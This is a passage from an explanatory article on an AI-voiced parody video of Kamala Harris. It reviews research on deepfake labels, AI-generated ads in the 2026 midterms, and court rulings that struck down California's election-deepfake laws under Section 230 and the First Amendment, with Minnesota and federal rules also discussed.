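The findings about John Carter may not apply to Kamala Harris, though. Participants knew almost nothing about Carter except what the video showed them, while most Americans already had a view of Harris. Carter also confessed to a crime, whereas Kohls's fake Harris mostly insulted herself. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that putting a fake video inside a fictional story may have confused participants about what to judge.

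Labels worked better in other experiments. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, whose second experiment had nearly 1,000 participants, a warning made a deepfake of an alleged witness seem more fake and less reliable. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) is closer to the July video because it used fabricated statements attributed to a real politician, Biden. In one, he says of Harris, "I had to pick her to get the Black vote", an insult much like "diversity hire". Labels helped people, especially Biden's critics, tell the fabrications from the real statements.

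Labeling AI-generated content may keep people from being fooled without making it much less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels on written policy arguments. Nearly 95% of participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, but the AI labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were. That makes sense, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. The same may be true of satire, since the audience is supposed to know the scene is invented and take the point anyway.

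Farid said something similar in July 2024: the words were more powerful in Harris's voice, even if most people didn't believe it was her. If he was right, a "parody" label on Musk's post would have protected people who would otherwise have been fooled, but done little about the video's effect on everyone else. None of these experiments used Kohls's video, so they can't show how many people it fooled or whether it changed any votes.

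### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Two years later, campaigns were making such videos themselves. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to a count by the journalism organisation Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

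By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, with $137 million spent on them. More than 70% carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The true share may be higher, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for AI disclaimers, and the ads they missed are more likely to have none (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026).

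These sums include spending on videos that only used AI to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, so not all of the money went to deepfakes. But one ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, was about as extreme as Kohls's video. It showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, while Walker reports that it drew on real remarks by Talarico, with some of the wording changed and some of the context missing. The real remarks arguably make the ad harder to recognize as fake than the Harris parody, because viewers who remember them have a reason to believe the rest.

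FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that these advertisements can backfire on the candidates who use them, and the spending doesn't prove that they win votes. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better "just letting the quotes speak for themselves".

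## Can a state ban or label a video like this one?

So far, California mostly cannot ban or label a video like this one. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez ruled against two state laws on election deepfakes, one aimed at online platforms and the other at people who post them. California has appealed the platform ruling, and the appeals court does not appear to have decided yet.

Governor Newsom promised a law on 28 July 2024, two days after Kohls posted his video. He shared a screenshot of a news story about Musk's repost and wrote that such a video "should be illegal". On 17 September he signed three bills. That day he announced that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal in the state of California", according to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026).

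Lawmakers introduced AB 2655 and AB 2839 in February 2024, five months before the video existed, so it did not inspire the bills, but it may have affected them. The legislature sped up AB 2655 after Newsom's post, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). Kohls's lawyers say in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that legislators worked with Newsom's office to replace AB 2839's exception for satire with a labelling requirement. Both accounts come from lawyers suing the state.

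### What the three laws required

AB 2655 and AB 2839 both dealt with "materially deceptive content", meaning audio or visual media that someone has digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record.

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. It required them to let residents report suspected deepfakes and to answer each report within 36 hours. From 120 days before an election until election day, a platform had 72 hours to remove a reported video if it showed a candidate saying something she never said and was reasonably likely to harm her reputation or her chances of winning. Earlier in the campaign, and for some advertisements, a label was enough. Candidates, officials and prosecutors could ask a court to order a platform to comply, but could not claim damages. The law exempted satire and parody without requiring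 a label. It was due to take effect in January 2025, after the presidential election.

AB 2839 took effect as soon as Newsom signed it. It banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content with malice, which here meant knowing the content was false or recklessly ignoring whether it was. The law allowed parody only if it was labeled. Anyone who received content that violated the law could sue for damages.

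The third law, AB 2355, requires political committees to disclose when they use AI to generate or substantially alter an advertisement. Kohls did not challenge it, and had little reason to because he is an individual YouTuber.

### Would AB 2839 have covered the Harris video?

AB 2839 did not apply to the July posts because it was not yet law. But Kohls wanted to keep sharing his videos, so he needed to know what would happen if he reposted this one in October.

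Several parts of the definition are easy to apply. Kohls deliberately used AI to make the voice, and he knew that Harris had never spoken the lines. She was a candidate, and an October post would have fallen within the 120 days before the election. The video, in which she calls herself incompetent, was meant to make her look bad, but it is harder to say whether it was "reasonably likely" to cost her votes.

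It is difficult to say whether a reasonable person would have taken the video for an authentic record, and California's position on this changed. In 2024 its lawyers told the court that a voter who saw the video could have concluded it was real. They later argued that the law didn't cover the plaintiffs' humour because it was parody, which isn't presented as authentic. When Mendez asked about the Harris video at a hearing in August 2025, the state's lawyer took no position.

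In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided that AB 2839 covered the video. He noted that AI had reproduced the voice and that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' work for the real thing. This is a broad reading of the law, since a few confused viewers don't prove that a reasonable person would be fooled. But a comedian deciding whether to post such a video could not safely have relied on a narrower reading.

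Kohls had put "PARODY" in his title, but AB 2839's parody exception required a label in the video itself: "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." The label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls had kept the "Harris for President" branding, so all eleven words would have had to be at least as large as that lettering. His lawyers said such a label would not fit. Mendez agreed that it would often fill the whole screen, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

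Kohls labeled the video a parody in its title and it still spread widely, which weakens that last point. His objection to the label's size is much stronger than his objection to having any label at all.

AB 2839 also allowed lawsuits against people who republished deceptive content. If Musk had shared the video in October 2024, knowing the voice was fake, he could have faced a claim.

### Why Section 230 stopped the platform law

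Kohls's lawyers sued minutes after Newsom signed the bills. The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who wanted to repost the Harris video, sued separately on 30 September. X Corp. joined the litigation in November, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The video platform Rumble also sued.

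On 5 August 2025 Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. Section 230 is the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. It blocks a state-law claim if the defendant runs an online service, somebody else supplied the content, and the claim treats the service as the publisher of that content. Nobody disputed the first two conditions, so the case depended on whether AB 2655 treated X and Rumble as publishers.

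Mendez held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 by treating platforms as publishers, since taking content down is something publishers do and adding a label is similar to editing. He found that the reporting system conflicted too, because it existed to trigger removals and labels. Section 230 also protects platforms that give users tools for restricting objectionable material, but under AB 2655 a platform could build such a tool and still be sued if officials thought it inadequate. Mendez considered this a further conflict.

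California argues on appeal that platforms make no publishing decisions under AB 2655, because the law leaves them no choice about what to remove. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking away a publisher's choice. The precedents favour X Corp. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2009 that making a company liable for failing to remove a post treats the company as a publisher.

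California also says the platforms' duty is only to obey a statute. But every statute creates a duty to obey it, so if this argument worked, Section 230 could never block a claim based on a statute. The state's point that AB 2655 didn't require constant monitoring is more reasonable, since most of the duties began with a user's report. Still, platforms had to find and remove copies of deepfakes they had already taken down, and the Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to removal as well as monitoring.

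In *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), FIRE, a free speech organisation, and TechFreedom, a technology policy group, ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold Mendez's ruling.

The law was hard to comply with because platforms had to know what politicians really said. It covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, as well as "elected officials," a term it didn't define. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review material by hand. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group that represents Rumble and the Bee, points out that platforms faced lawsuits for removing too little but no penalty for removing too much. A cautious company would therefore have removed parodies that the law exempted.

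### Why the First Amendment stopped the law on posters

Section 230 doesn't protect people from liability for videos they make themselves, so it could not decide whether AB 2839 was valid. For Kohls, the main question was free speech. Mendez suspended nearly all of the law on 2 October 2024, two weeks after it took effect, and California did not appeal. On 29 August 2025 he ruled against the whole law.

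Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law limiting speech, applied to AB 2839. Under this test, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The test applied because AB 2839 singled out speech about elections. The law also treated opinions differently, since a deepfake that made Harris look incompetent could be illegal while one that made her look heroic was not. And it favoured some speakers by letting candidates post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer and giving broadcasters easier rules.

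California compared its law to the rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows, but Mendez thought the differences were too great. Defamation law compensates people for harm to their reputations, whereas AB 2839 punished content that was merely likely to do harm, including to a candidate's "electoral prospects". Fraud requires that someone rely on a lie and suffer for it, and AB 2839 had no such requirement. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 2012 that the First Amendment can protect even deliberate lies, in a case about a man who lied about winning a military medal.

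AB 2839 differed most from defamation law in who could sue. Defamation law lets the person defamed sue, but under AB 2839 a stranger who received the Harris video could have sued Kohls, even if Harris didn't mind it. Mendez feared that people would use such lawsuits to harass their political opponents.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) supported the state by comparing AB 2839 to laws against impersonating government officials and using someone's likeness without permission. This comparison fits a cloned voice better than defamation does, because the wrong is taking someone's identity, whatever the voice is made to say. But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws.

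Mendez sided with California on one point, accepting that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He cited the New Hampshire robocalls and evidence from the state's expert that deepfakes can confuse voters and damage trust in results. But in the case over AB 2655, the plaintiffs' expert, Christopher Lucas, said studies had found only small or statistically insignificant effects compared with false text, and California's expert admitted that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers was limited.

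Mendez objected to the means California had chosen and listed several narrower options. The state could rely on existing privacy, copyright and defamation laws, let only the candidates harmed sue, or ban only false statements about facts such as when and where to vote. It could also ban false speech that actually interferes with voting. A law of that last kind might cover the New Hampshire calls but not the Harris video, which gave no voting instructions.

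Mendez also suggested answering deepfakes with fact-checks, and accepted the plaintiffs' evidence that X's Community Notes were a workable alternative. The July video counts somewhat against that view, since Musk's post still had no note by the following Monday. But California had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that it hadn't seriously tried them.

He separately ruled that the law was unconstitutionally vague, because people couldn't tell in advance what would break it. Whether a video harms a candidate depends on who watches it. He gave the example of a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please some voters and repel others. The state's refusal to say whether its law covered the Harris video also weakened its case.

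California asked Judge Mendez to keep the parody label requirement and strike down only its rule about letter size. He refused, reasoning that the law would then require labels on jokes but not on more harmful deepfakes. That part of the ruling is less convincing, because AB 2839 didn't require labels on most other deceptive content for the simple reason that it banned that content outright. But Mendez had already found the ban unconstitutional, and without it the label rule would have applied mainly to comedians and candidates.

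AB 2355 may be easier to defend. California wanted Mendez to judge the parody label by the more lenient test that courts use for campaign finance disclosures. He said satire was too different, but AB 2355 covers political committees' own advertisements, so it is much closer to a campaign finance disclosure rule.

### Whom the rulings protect

The injunction stops state officials from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, the Bee and Rickert, the three plaintiffs in that part of the case. It doesn't formally protect anyone else, and it doesn't mention private people who might sue. Another satirist could cite Mendez's reasoning, but a different judge would not have to follow it.

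The protection against AB 2655 is wider but less secure. The injunction covers X and Rumble, and California promised in a separate agreement with Kohls, the Bee and Rickert not to enforce the law against any online service provider. That promise ends if the Ninth Circuit overturns the ruling on Section 230.

The appeal, number 25-6138, covers only AB 2655. California filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the plaintiffs answered in March. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, counted eleven outside briefs on the plaintiffs' side. A California win on Section 230 wouldn't necessarily end the case, because Mendez never decided whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. The plaintiffs have asked the Ninth Circuit to strike the law down on that ground too.

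Newsom's office continued to support labels after the August 2025 ruling on AB 2655. A spokesperson called "commonsense labeling requirements for deep fakes" important to election integrity, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet.

### Minnesota and other states

Kohls also sued over a Minnesota law, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, as his co-plaintiff. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake without the consent of the person shown, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or influence an election. It applies only in set periods before elections.

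In January 2025 a federal judge, Laura Provinzino, refused to suspend Minnesota's law, which defines a deepfake as realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it. Because Kohls labelled his videos as parody, she found that he was in no real danger of prosecution and had no standing to sue. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed, which undercut her claim that she needed urgent help. Mendez, however, later read AB 2839 as covering the Harris video despite the word "PARODY" in its title.

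In the Minnesota case, the state's expert on deepfakes, the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, used ChatGPT to help draft his declaration, which cited articles that don't exist. Judge Provinzino refused to consider the declaration.

X Corp. separately challenged the Minnesota law in April 2025, relying on Section 230 as well as the First Amendment. Its position differs from Kohls's because a platform hosts deepfakes from people who don't label them.

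More than half of the states now have laws on election deepfakes, and many of those laws allow such videos if they carry a disclosure. The California rulings don't bind courts elsewhere, but challengers are using each case to support the next. In its Ninth Circuit brief, Alliance Defending Freedom cites a January 2026 decision from Hawaii, where the Bee had also sued.

### Federal rules

No federal law bans election deepfakes in general. The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images, and the FCC's ruling on cloned voices covers only phone calls. Federal election law does forbid candidates and their agents from fraudulently speaking for an opponent in a way that damages that opponent. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule for AI and said this ban applies whatever technology someone uses. The ban would be hard to apply to Kohls, who was neither a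 candidate nor, as far as anyone has shown, working for one.

A fake video endorsement by Harris appeared in Carroll County, Maryland, in June 2026. A ban like AB 2839's main one, which covered fakes of candidates, would not cover that video, because Harris was not on the ballot and held no office. A law that covered fake endorsements would still have the vagueness problem if it depended on harm to a candidate. Trump won Carroll County easily in 2024, so Harris's support might help a Democrat there in a primary but hurt the same person in November.
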